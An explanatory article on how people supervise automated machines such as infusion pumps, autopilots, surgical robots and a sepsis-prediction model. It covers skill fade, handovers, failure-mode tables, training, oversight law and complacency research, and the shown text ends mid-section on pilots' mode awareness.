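# Supervising automated machines in medicine and aviation: skills, handovers and communication between engineers and clinicians

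## What supervising an automated machine involves

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person, the supervisor, sets it up, watches it and steps in when needed. An airline pilot works this way for most of a flight, with the autopilot holding course and height. Radiotherapy operators also work this way, as do nurses whose patients are on infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a controlled rate. The supervisor usually had no part in designing the machine and could not repair it.

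The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) pointed out that a manager gives general directives, which staff turn into detailed actions, and receives summaries in return. In their strict meaning of the term, the computer closes a control loop by measuring the effect of its own actions through sensors and correcting itself, with only blanket authorisation from the person. In their broad meaning, the computer turns commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a display, without necessarily checking the result. An ordinary infusion pump fits only the broad meaning as far as the patient is concerned, because it delivers the programmed rate whatever the drug is doing to the body. A pump that measured blood sugar and adjusted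 insulin to match would fit the strict one. Supervisors may not be able to tell which kind of machine they are using, because they see and act only through the computer. This confusion is serious for a nurse, because with an ordinary pump only the staff are checking how the patient responds.

### The five tasks, with one pump

Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. An insulin pump in intensive care illustrates all five. *Considering human-machine interaction*, University of York guidance on AI in clinical settings, works through the design of a pump that would adjust the dose by itself.

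Planning means deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop. Here the doctor and nurse decide how tightly to control the patient's blood sugar and whether to use the pump for this patient. A patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may need tighter control than usual, and in one of York's scenarios the pump fails to detect this.

Instructing means putting the plan into the machine. The nurse loads the syringe and enters the order. York's example includes a common situation in which the patient needs insulin that nobody has prescribed yet, and the doctor gives the order aloud. The pump normally requires an electronic order, so its designers have to allow a manual override and have the pump send the doctor reminders to complete the paperwork.

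Monitoring means watching the machine run and making small adjustments. Suppose the pump's algorithm estimates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different dosing scale and a 30% chance that the present one is right, so it changes scale and shows an uncertainty marker. The marker is useful only to a nurse who has some basis for judging whether the change was sensible.

Intervening means interrupting the automatic control to stop it, deal with an emergency or take over by hand. In York's version, the pump sounds an alarm and issues a takeover request when it predicts that it will lose control of the blood sugar. The nurse can review the reason, the doses so far and the projection.

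Learning means using experience to plan better next time, for instance by noting which patients the pump handles badly. Supervisors monitor and adjust the machine in a quick cycle, intervene and then give it new instructions at longer intervals, and use what they have learned to improve their plans most slowly. A nurse who moves between wards may never get to that last step.

Sheridan listed six tasks in his own report from the same year, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). He separated discovering that a machine has failed or finished from the watching that precedes it. The longer list is useful because a nurse can look at a pump every ten minutes and still not discover that it is giving the wrong dose.

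### Why the remaining work is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why these tasks are harder than they look. It is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge, a psychologist, begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer automates every task he or she can, which leaves people with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody chose to suit them.

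After automation, the operator usually still has to watch the machine and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong. Bainbridge discussed takeover first. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automation may be a novice again when they have to take over. Because something has gone wrong by then, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has neither.

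Knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need a picture of what the process is doing now, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants, Bainbridge noted, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge to get the feel of the process, but a supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

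Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A worse problem is that no person can check the computer's decisions in real time, because designers install it to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job "an impossible task" for this reason, since the supervisor can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

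Her last irony was that the most successful systems, the ones that rarely need a human hand, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and some parts of her argument are better supported than others. Studies supported her claims about the limits of attention and the clumsiness of inexperienced operators. She also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills, but she had not established this. Her argument also depends on the process. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she recommended automatic shutdown, which removes most of the problem of an operator having to take over. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight. An infusion pump can stop itself safely for some patients, but not for one whose blood pressure depends on the drug it delivers.

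In a 2017 review also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch tested the argument against three decades of accidents, several of which he had helped to investigate at the US National Transportation Safety Board. He concluded that the ironies were unresolved but that accidents had become rarer. Two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge published; when Strauch wrote, the most recent fatal one involving a jet airliner was in 2013. He credited more reliable hardware and software, better procedures, oversight and training, and instruments that warn pilots of terrain, bad weather and other aircraft. Bainbridge's argument therefore concerns the failures that remain and is not a case against automating. Strauch found that her predictions about those failures had held up well.

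He described three crews, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, who relied on the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, to control their airspeed and did not notice during the landing approach that the speed was wrong. The 1984 aircraft landed in New York 30 knots too fast. The 2009 crew, approaching Amsterdam, had selected 144 knots and let the speed fall to 107. The repetition is striking because airlines around the world read accident reports closely.

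One irony Strauch added is that automation can hide a weak operator. The captain in a 1994 crash at Columbus, Ohio, had a record of failed flight tests and habitually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. On his last approach the autopilot held the flight path accurately, but he had to control the airspeed himself, and it dropped until the wings could no longer support the aircraft. Another irony is that designers add more functions than any affordable training can cover. The US aviation regulator found in 2013 that pilots in many cases taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. Strauch's cases show how supervision breaks down, but nearly all of them are failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often supervisors cope.

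### Knowledge of the patient and knowledge of the machine

Good supervision draws on knowledge of the patient or the flight, such as how ill the person is or what the weather is like at the destination. It also draws on knowledge of the machine, including what it measures, what it ignores and how it behaves at its limits. In a hospital, one person rarely has both kinds of knowledge.

The clinician knows the patient and how to work the controls, but may know nothing more about the machine. Intensive care nurses interviewed for *Technology use in pediatric cardiovascular surgery intensive care nursing*, a 2026 study, said their device training mostly covered basic operation and left them unprepared for complicated situations. These are the nurses' own impressions from one specialised field, not a test of what they could do.

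A clinical engineer installs, maintains and investigates the hospital's equipment. NSHCS, the body that oversees the training of scientists for England's health service, expects trainees to operate a wide range of devices, test their electrical safety, and understand their clinical uses, risks and limitations. So the engineer knows something about how the equipment is used in care, but not about the particular patient being treated. In radiotherapy, the medical physicist has a similar role, calibrating the radiation equipment and checking doses. The manufacturer's engineer knows the software and the reasons for its design, but works for a different organisation, perhaps in a different country.

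Even a simple machine can depend on several of these people. A "smart" infusion pump carries a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits that the pump checks each order against. England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, found that hospitals need software to load the library, download records of use and track which version each pump is running, as well as specialist staff to maintain all this. A nurse may rely on a limit that a pharmacist chose and a technician loaded, without having met either of them.

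Sheridan and Hennessy observed that both the operator's and the designer's ideas of a machine may differ from how it really works. They reported a proposal to make the reasons for a machine's design available to operators at the machine itself. Those reasons matter most in an emergency, when someone must judge whether overriding a safety interlock is acceptable.

Sheridan put this in mathematical form, separating how much a person knows from whether it is right. He measured knowledge as the reduction in uncertainty, in bits, compared with having no idea. Take a pump that could be in any of 16 states. A nurse who is sure which one has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of knowledge. An engineer who gives one state a probability of a half and two others a quarter each has 2.5 bits. By this measure the nurse knows more, even if the nurse is wrong. Sheridan therefore needed another quantity, calibration, and one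 of his formulas for it is

C = Σ q log (q / p)

where p is the probability that the person gives to each state, q is the probability in a reference model (the truth, or another person's beliefs), and the sum runs over all the states. A perfect match gives zero. If the person gives zero probability to a state that the reference allows, C becomes infinite, and no amount of evidence will then bring the person round by ordinary updating. A nurse certain that the pump cannot misdose and an engineer certain that the nurse must have pressed the wrong key are both in this position.

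### Aviation as the usual comparison

Writers on hospital safety turn to aviation first because of its safety record. Kapur, Parand and colleagues (2015), in *Aviation and healthcare*, reported that hours flown worldwide roughly doubled between 1993 and 2013, to about 54 million a year, while annual deaths fell from about 450 to 250. Aviation also automated early, so much of the research on supervising machines comes from studies of the cockpit.

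The difference between pilots and clinicians that matters most for supervision is how well they know the particular machine. Pilots fly one or two types of aircraft. Under eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, the American rule in force in August 2026, they need a qualification for the specific type to command a large or jet-powered aircraft, with narrow exceptions. A clinician's licence permits them to treat patients but doesn't certify them on any model of pump or ventilator, and they may use many different models. *Using simulation to explore the impact of device design on the learning* cites earlier work reporting that UK hospital trusts commonly have more than 30 different infusion devices.

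Other differences push the same way.

| | Aviation | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Displays partly standardised across aircraft | Little standardisation of design |
| Checks on the supervisor | Proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator | UK doctors revalidate every five years |
| Length of an episode | Usually 1 to 10 hours, with one crew | Days or longer, with many changes of staff |
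| The person in their care | A healthy passenger | A sick patient, often involved in treatment decisions |

The entries come from Kapur and colleagues, who concluded that healthcare can learn much from aviation but has to adapt the lessons. York's guidance includes a similar caution. As a rough guide for supervision, findings about human attention and memory should carry over, since nurses and pilots have the same kind of brain. Findings about the performance of trained pilots carry over much less readily, because that performance depends on type qualification and six-monthly checks, and most hospitals have nothing equivalent for their machines.

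### Where oversight passes from one party to another

Supervision is most exposed when it changes hands, and it does so at three points.

In a takeover, control passes from the machine to a person. Strauch described a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust, until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disconnected. The aircraft rolled into a spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control only shortly before it would have hit the sea. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the person takes over late, when the problem is at its worst.

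At a handover, responsibility passes to someone who may not know how the machine has been set. In another of Strauch's cases, the captain of a cruise ship and his deputy had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander and alarms sounded, they raised the limit on how sharply it could turn, which quietened the alarms. They then gave the watch to the second mate, who did not know about the settings, and left the bridge. As the turns grew, he reasonably took the wheel, but his steering made them worse. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

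Engineers and the people who use a machine have to share what they know about it with each other. In the 2013 accident at San Francisco, the autothrottle had stopped controlling airspeed after the pilots reduced thrust by hand. Boeing had not told its customers that this could happen, and neither the pilots nor the airline's instructors knew. Users, in turn, see odd behaviour first, and engineers can correct it only if it is reported to them in a form they can act on. The Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s, in which a radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, are the standard example of such reporting failing.

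## Working out what the supervisor must know and who will know it

Few people in a hospital understand both the patient and the machine, so whoever sets up the supervision has to decide what knowledge it needs and who will supply it. Starting from the ways the machine can fail and asking who would have to notice each one works better than relying on job titles and training certificates, which are a poor guide. A nurse who has done the pump course may be able to load a syringe and silence an alarm but still not recognise that a pump is calculating the dose in the wrong units.

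Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to list each function of a device, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. Designers use the list to improve the device. Someone planning supervision can use the same list to work out what the supervisor must know, and add columns for who will know it.

### From a list of failures to a named person

1. List what the machine does, one function to a line. Include functions that are easy to overlook, such as storing dose limits and sounding alarms.
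2. Write down how each function can fail. It might stop, do too much or too little, act at the wrong moment, or work perfectly on wrong information.
3. For each failure, write down what a person beside the machine or the patient would see or hear. If the answer is "nothing", write that.
4. Write down what the person must know to make sense of the cue, keeping facts about the patient apart from facts about the machine.
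5. Write down the action, and how long there is to take it before the patient comes to harm.
6. Name the role that has the knowledge, and check that someone in that role is on duty or on call at night.

Filling in this list takes at least a nurse, a clinical engineer and someone from the manufacturer, because each will leave blanks that another can fill. The list also depends on what the manufacturer discloses. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, could not have listed the failures of a flight-control function that Boeing had left out of their manuals.

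A real case illustrates the kind of problem the table has to identify. In *How Infusion Device Interface Design Contributes to Adverse Events*, Nemeth, Conran and colleagues described a resident, a doctor in specialist training, who had to give two drugs from a two-syringe pump in the operating room. The pump's drug library did not include the second drug, the sedative dexmedetomidine, so the resident planned to use the settings for another drug with similar dosing. The senior doctor thought this might mislead colleagues about which drug was running, and asked the resident to enter dexmedetomidine under its own name.

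That was the more cautious choice, but it required clearing the pump first. This model had no "clear" function, so the resident switched it off and on again, as staff did with other syringe pumps there. The resident then entered the patient's weight using a different mode, and the pump changed the dose units from micrograms per kilogram per hour to micrograms per kilogram per minute without indicating the change. The patient began to receive an hour's dose every minute. The senior doctor noticed that the patient's heart had slowed and that too much of the syringe had emptied, and the two doctors reversed the overdose.

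The table below includes that failure and four others. It is illustrative because it combines an ordinary intensive care pump with the self-adjusting insulin pump in York's guidance, and the times are rough guesses. A real table has to be based on the specific pump and ward.

| Function and failure | Visible cue | Knowledge needed to read it | Action | Time available | Who has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
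| Calculates the rate: units change from per hour to per minute | Units on the screen; syringe emptying fast; slow heart rate | When the pump resets its units; how long a syringe should last | Stop the drug, treat the patient, reprogram | Minutes | Clinical engineer (the reset); nurse (syringe and heart rate) |
| Adjusts insulin: sensor reads too high, so the pump gives too much | A blood test that disagrees with the sensor | That sedation hides the signs of low blood sugar; what throws the sensor off | Stop the insulin, retest, give glucose | Perhaps 15 to 30 minutes | Nurse (the patient); manufacturer (the sensor) |
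| Delivers the drug: a line carrying a blood-pressure drug blocks | Falling blood pressure, then a pressure alarm | That the alarm comes late at slow flow rates; that clearing the line can release a surge of drug | Relieve the pressure safely, restore the flow | A few minutes at most | Nurse (the patient); clinical engineer (the alarm delay) |
| Checks the order: drug library holds an out-of-date limit | Nothing except a version number | Which version is current; the right dose range | Hold the order, call the pharmacy | Until the infusion starts | Pharmacist |
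| Calls for help: the takeover request does not sound | Nothing | When it should have sounded | Check patient and syringe on a schedule | Until the next check | Clinical engineer (alarm tests); nurse (the patient) |

In the dexmedetomidine case, neither doctor knew that a reset had changed the units. The senior doctor caught the error by knowing the drug and checking the syringe. Clinical knowledge can therefore make up for not knowing about the machine, but only after the harm has begun to show. Knowing about the reset would have prevented the overdose, and in most hospitals the person most likely to know is an engineer in another building.

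The time column shows whether that matters. Noticing the cue, reaching someone who understands it and carrying out the action must together take less time than it takes for harm to occur. Suppose a 50 ml syringe should run at 2 ml an hour, so that it lasts 25 hours. At 60 times that rate it is empty in 25 minutes. A nurse who checks every hour could miss the whole event, and an engineer who takes half an hour to answer a call would be too late. Either the nurse has to know about the reset, or the pump has to be changed so that it no longer resets.

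Where the cue column reads "nothing", the hospital needs a scheduled check, or a change to the machine that makes the failure visible, because better training in reading cues will not help. Out-of-date or altered software is a difficult case because a pump can look the same after an update. PSQH's *Unintended Consequences of Smart Pumps*, a hospital case report, warns that users may not see changes to a pump's dosing algorithms, and that by then they may depend on its safety software.

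### Where studies found the gaps

Aviation examined its own gaps in a large study, FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). A working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers studied how airline crews use flight path management systems. These include the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system, a computer that holds the route and guides the autopilot along it. The group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports by pilots and air traffic staff about their own incidents. It also had summary data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights and interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

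Investigators had identified some lack of knowledge in over 40% of the 26 accidents and in 30% of the major incidents. One gap was an incomplete understanding of how the automatic systems work together. An autopilot and an autothrottle each have several modes, which determine what they control, and changing the mode of one can alter what the other does. Crews did not always know the limits of these modes or when a system would switch from one to another. Other gaps concerned flying itself, such as how to recover from a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

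The group selected events that involved flight path systems, so these percentages do not apply to all accidents. Accident files also do not show how many uneventful flights had crews with the same gaps. The observed flights provide some evidence on this. When observers rated a crew's use of automation as poor or marginal, a bad effect on the flight path was much more likely if they had also noted a lack of knowledge. Observers gave high ratings to crews who could anticipate what the aircraft would do after a mode change, but they treated a lack of anticipation as normal and seldom marked it down. So the gap seems to be common and usually harmless. The group also found that pilots frequently deal with risks and malfunctions successfully, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

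This is sobering for hospitals because these pilots had passed examinations on the specific aircraft. In a Boeing survey that the FAA group cited, 61% of pilots repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft type. Only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately, and 62% needed three to twelve months of ordinary flying to feel comfortable with the system.

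The group's interviews suggest a reason. Trainers said that courses often taught pilots which buttons to press when a flight went to plan, but little about getting back to the planned path after leaving it. In the terms of the pump table, the courses covered functions but largely skipped failures. Nemeth (2011), in *The Safety of Medical Devices*, made the same complaint about hospitals, where device training leaves out what to do when things go wrong. In FAA's *ACT ARC Rec 19 3*, a later advisory committee was still concerned that complexity made it hard for pilots to detect when cockpit information was late or incomplete.

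Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, watched anaesthetists use a new computerised monitoring system during 22 heart and chest operations. In most of these, a machine temporarily did the work of the patient's heart and lungs. The monitoring system combined displays and automated functions that had previously been separate. It created extra mental and physical work, which tended to arrive when the doctors were already busiest, a pattern researchers call clumsy automation.

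The anaesthetists coped by changing the system's set-up and adapting their own way of working to what they could not change. The Lantern, Ohio State's student newspaper, reported that no patients were harmed. A companion study of nurses who supervised infusion pumps for pregnant women at home found similar problems, including long command sequences that the nurses had to remember. Woods, an engineering professor, warned in the Lantern report that poor feedback from the devices could still prevent users from catching an error in time.

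Twenty-two operations with one new system cannot establish how common clumsy automation is, but the study does affect how the table should be filled in. The time available has to be the time at the worst moment of the case, when the person with the knowledge has the least attention to spare. Staff workarounds, such as the resident switching the pump off to clear it, are also a good source for the list of failures. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, a report on new technology in heart surgery, recommends studying workarounds because they show how people actually process information and make decisions.

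Evidence on infusion pumps suggests that nurses and doctors do not pick up the missing knowledge on the job. Nunnally, Nemeth and colleagues (2004), in *Lost in menuspace*, tested experienced staff at a large city teaching hospital on programming pumps and found in early results that more experience did not bring more proficiency. They thought the complicated menus kept users from forming a reliable mental picture of how the pump works, so users lost their place in the menus. In 2011, Nemeth wrote that a five-year study had found that both junior and experienced clinicians routinely got "lost in menuspace". He gave no figures for how often, and the pumps are now old.

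Newer tests suggest that the problem may persist. In a usability test of an infusion pump, Wan, Zhang and colleagues recorded 79 difficult operations, 9 near misses and 36 failures. Yet participants could generally complete the tasks, described the pump as user-friendly and thought they were unlikely to make programming errors. Asking staff whether they understand a device therefore seems a poor way to fill in the knowledge column.

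Alerts from AI monitors are difficult in a different way because the user may not know what prompted them. In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced a chest-worn sensor in its bone marrow transplant unit to track patients' heart rate, temperature and breathing. According to a news story held by the AI Incident Database, it often produced alerts that nurses found hard to interpret. In other words, the unit had not worked out what nurses needed to know to use the alerts.

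### Training the clinician

Once the table shows a gap, the hospital can teach the clinician, put a specialist between the clinician and the machine, or simplify the machine so that nobody needs the missing knowledge.

For an idea of what serious training involves, the most useful current model is robotic surgery. A surgical robot doesn't operate by itself. The surgeon moves the instruments from a console while the system scales the movements and removes tremor, so this is supervisory control only in Sheridan and Hennessy's broad sense. In RCS England's *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), the Royal College of Surgeons of England recommended the following minimum for established surgeons:

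- an online course, with an assessed part on the specific robot
- about 30 hours on a simulator or practice models, scoring above 90% on every measure of dexterity and accuracy
- observation of at least two operations by a proctor, an experienced robotic surgeon who supervises the learner
- ten operations at the console under a proctor who can take control at any point, or five for surgeons who have completed a robotics fellowship
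- approval by a hospital committee before independent practice, specific to the model of robot where appropriate

The content of training matters as much as the hours. Learners practise emergency undocking, which means detaching the robot from the patient quickly. RCS England also advised hospitals to train whole teams, because the surgeon may sit away from the patient, without a sense of touch or a direct view. Assistants repeat instructions back, and some teams decide before the operation who will do what if they have to undock. The manufacturer trains people on the device and surgeons learn the operation separately, which sensibly divides knowledge of the machine from knowledge of the patient.

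Surgeons must meet a continuing standard to keep their approval. In the College's example, they pass ten core simulator exercises every two years and log at least 20 highly complex operations a year. Anyone who has not used the robot for more than 60 days repeats the exercises or operates under observation. Surgeons who do more than 50 cases a year are exempt.

The College described all these numbers as indicative, because good long-term evidence is still sparse, and England has no national requirement or validated accreditation system behind them. The College also states in its guidance that case numbers alone cannot establish competence, and recommends video recordings and patient outcomes as further evidence.

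A hospital also could not copy the whole scheme for every device. Many UK trusts have 30 or more infusion devices. At 30 hours of simulator time for each, a nurse would need at least 900 hours, or 24 weeks of full-time work, before supervising a patient. Training on this scale makes sense for a surgeon with one robot or a pilot with one type of aircraft, but ward nurses need a short list of the failures that leave no time to call anyone.

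Some aviation writers still put training first. In *The 'automation problem'*, Pooley (2014), a captain and former head of airline safety, argued that the root of the problem is how airlines select and train pilots rather than how manufacturers design aircraft. He contrasted crashes in which pilots did not understand their aircraft with the Qantas A380 that suffered an engine failure in 2010. That crew abandoned the response prompted by the aircraft's screens, worked out their own from what they knew, and landed safely. His argument is strong for failures that no checklist covers, because someone then has to reason from an understanding of the machine. But his evidence that the successful crews were better selected and trained is weak, because he inferred it from their success.

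There is also evidence that training has limits. One airline told the FAA working group that its pilots still had trouble understanding some of the systems, even though it trained them far beyond the minimum. Other operators said that required manoeuvres already filled their courses, so adding a topic meant dropping another.

### Putting a specialist in between

Hospitals already use specialists for knowledge that a clinician cannot be expected to have. A medical physicist checks the output of a radiotherapy machine before patients arrive, and a clinical engineer tests a pump's alarms in the workshop. These checks take hours or days. They suit two of the faults in the pump table, the out-of-date drug library and the alarm that fails to sound, because someone can look for these before they affect a patient. They are too slow to help when a line becomes blocked during the night.

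Duke University Hospital in North Carolina tried a specialist who works in real time. Its Sepsis Watch program uses a machine learning model to estimate which emergency patients will develop sepsis in the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) describes how the model updates every hour from electronic records and sorts patients into coloured cards: black for those who already meet the sepsis criteria, then red, orange and yellow for decreasing risk. Rapid response nurses watch the cards from elsewhere in the hospital. For a black or red card, a nurse reads the patient's record and telephones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse follows up to make sure that staff order and complete the standard treatment steps.

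Duke chose nurses who already had experience with deteriorating patients, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. The nurses had extensive in-person training, while the doctors heard about the program at meetings and by email. Both groups learned how well the model performed overall and saw examples of patients whose sepsis it had detected hours before they were diagnosed.

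Four months after the launch, Sandhu began interviewing seven of the doctors and eight of the nurses. Members of both groups said they did not know enough to judge whether the model was valid. So the nurses, the specialists between the machine and the doctors, did not know the machine much better than the doctors did. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, one of the nurses' leaders told *WIRED* that when doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, she had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm".

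The nurses did supply clinical judgement, and time to use it. They checked each alert against the record before calling a doctor, and learned to open the call with a detail from the patient's notes to show they had checked. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, called this repair work. They wrote that the nurses had to manage the hospital's hierarchy and the doctors' feelings for the model to be of any use, and that the hospital tended not to see or value this effort. Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2019), drawing on the same program in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, argued that making a model's reasoning interpretable is a limited way to ensure that the model is accurate and that someone is accountable for it.

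Doctors complained about the arrangement. One said that every call disrupted his or her work. Another had worked out that the model gave heavy weight to blood cultures, which doctors order when they suspect infection. That doctor said a call came about an hour after every such order, and so reported a suspicion the doctor already had. Facts like this about a machine belong in the knowledge column, but the doctor had to discover this one from the calls.

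Calls could also come late. A nurse said it might take an hour or two to reach a doctor who was resuscitating someone else. Since the model predicts four hours ahead, that delay uses up a quarter to a half of the warning time. This is tolerable for sepsis but would be far too long for an overdose from a pump.

Fifteen interviews at one hospital are enough to identify such problems, but not to show whether patients did better. The interviewees were also volunteers, and four had helped develop the program. Several doctors thought the system would be more useful in hospitals with less experience of sepsis. This is plausible, but those hospitals may also be the least able to spare nurses to run it.

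### Simplifying the machine

The remaining option is to design the machine so that nobody needs the knowledge. If a pump kept its units after a restart, or showed a large warning when they changed, the table would no longer need a row for unit changes, and nobody would have to train or be on call for them.

The study *graphical user interface simplifies infusion pump programming* tested this idea with a syringe pump interface that clearly displayed the pump's operating state in more than one place. Its designers first used failure modes and effects analysis to find the likely programming errors. Anaesthesia residents then tested it against a commercial pump's interface in a laboratory and a simulator. They made fewer programming errors with the new design and had a lower workload, partly because it needed fewer keystrokes. With minimal training, they were also quick to identify faults already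 present in the pump. The design achieved something that years of practice had not for the experienced staff who got lost in ordinary menus. However, the setting was artificial, and residents in a test have fewer distractions than nurses on a night shift.

A larger set of figures supports the same conclusion. Nemeth reviewed 1,573 recalls of medical devices in the United States between January 2006 and May 2008 and judged that 810 of them, just over half, involved a problem with how the device suited its users. His analysis was unpublished, and his category was broad enough to include a patient chair whose back broke off.

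Simplifying has limits. Hospitals usually cannot redesign the machines they buy, so their influence is mostly at purchase, when they can ask to see the failure list and buy fewer models. Manufacturers also tend to add things. The FAA working group found that extra features and retrofits in older cockpits had increased what pilots needed to know and sometimes confused them. No interface can remove the need to know the patient. Even if an insulin pump has a clear screen, someone has to realise that a sedated patient will not complain of feeling faint.

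The evidence for the three choices comes from different machines and different kinds of study, so it cannot rank them outright, but the table can still guide the decision. If the missing knowledge is a quirk of the machine, like the change of units, simplifying the machine is the best answer, and training people to remember the quirk is a stopgap until the hospital can replace the pump. If the knowledge is deep and there are hours in which to act, a specialist is a better choice than teaching everyone. Training is best kept for failures that require an understanding of the patient and leave only minutes to act. Most hospitals will need some of each, and they should expect the specialist to need training too.

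### The authority and the time to act

A supervisor who knows what to do also needs permission to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) sets out four conditions from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise and deal with the risk, is in a fit state (not exhausted, for example), and is motivated to do the job properly. The pump table covers only the second condition, so a hospital should add to each row whether the named person may stop the machine without asking anyone.

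Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so a hospital should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to its devices.

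The articles set no number of hours or cases, so each hospital must decide what counts as competent. Authority to take over is easier to check than competence, but a supervisor may unexpectedly lack it. RCS England pointed out that a visiting proctor from Europe or the United States may advise a British surgeon during a robotic operation but cannot legally take over part of it if the surgeon gets into difficulty. The person in the room who knows the most is then not allowed to use the controls. The College asked the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the UK, to offer such proctors temporary registration.

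Supporting supervisors includes giving them enough time. Faas and colleagues asked people with a background in computer science or psychology to check an AI system's marking of students' answers. The participants knew the subject and had the right to object, but they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers, or on the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, but to do that they needed to know its strengths and weaknesses.

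## Watching a machine that is nearly always right

A supervisor can have the knowledge, authority and time to act, and still not notice that anything is wrong. If a machine makes a mistake once in a thousand uses, nearly every check confirms that it was right, so the person checking has less and less reason to look hard. Psychologists first studied this problem in pilots, and later in doctors using AI. They found that attention drifts to other work, that people stop checking a machine that behaves consistently, and that the display may not show what the machine is doing.

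### Attention and trust

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display is a limit on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare event. Watching is also tiring. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, drivers got worse at spotting hazards over time and reported high workload and stress.

Complacency is a different problem, in which a supervisor is awake and busy but checks the machine too little because they assume it is working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effects. Across two experiments, forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the gauges.

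*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in more detail, with results from 24 adults. There were 16 faults in each ten-minute period, and each fault moved a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. Usually the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. In one group, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every period for some people and 9 in every period for others. In the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

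After the first 40 minutes, people whose automation alternated in reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and in the 1993 results the difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. The researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still did not catch up with the other group.

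In this experiment, people whose automation always caught 14 faults were no more complacent than those whose automation always caught 9. Complacency seems to have depended more on whether the automation's reliability stayed constant than on how high it was. Warning people that the automation could fail was not enough to keep them checking it.

Some people in the 1993 experiments had only to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So complacency appeared when people had to combine watching with other work, as a nurse with several patients normally does. Giving someone the sole job of watching might solve that problem, although their vigilance would decline over a long shift.

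The participants were laboratory volunteers with nothing at stake, and a hospital would withdraw a pump that missed one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this. Such a machine would fail so rarely that an experiment would need to run for weeks.

### Losing track of the mode

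An attentive supervisor can still miss a fault if the display does not make it obvious. Pilots use the term "mode awareness" for knowing what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Wiener, who studied pilots in the first computerised cockpits, found that they most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, the engineering professor who also studied the operating-room monitors, tested pilots' mode awareness in the early 1990s. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built events into the flight to reveal what the pilots understood, and asked them questions during quiet periods.

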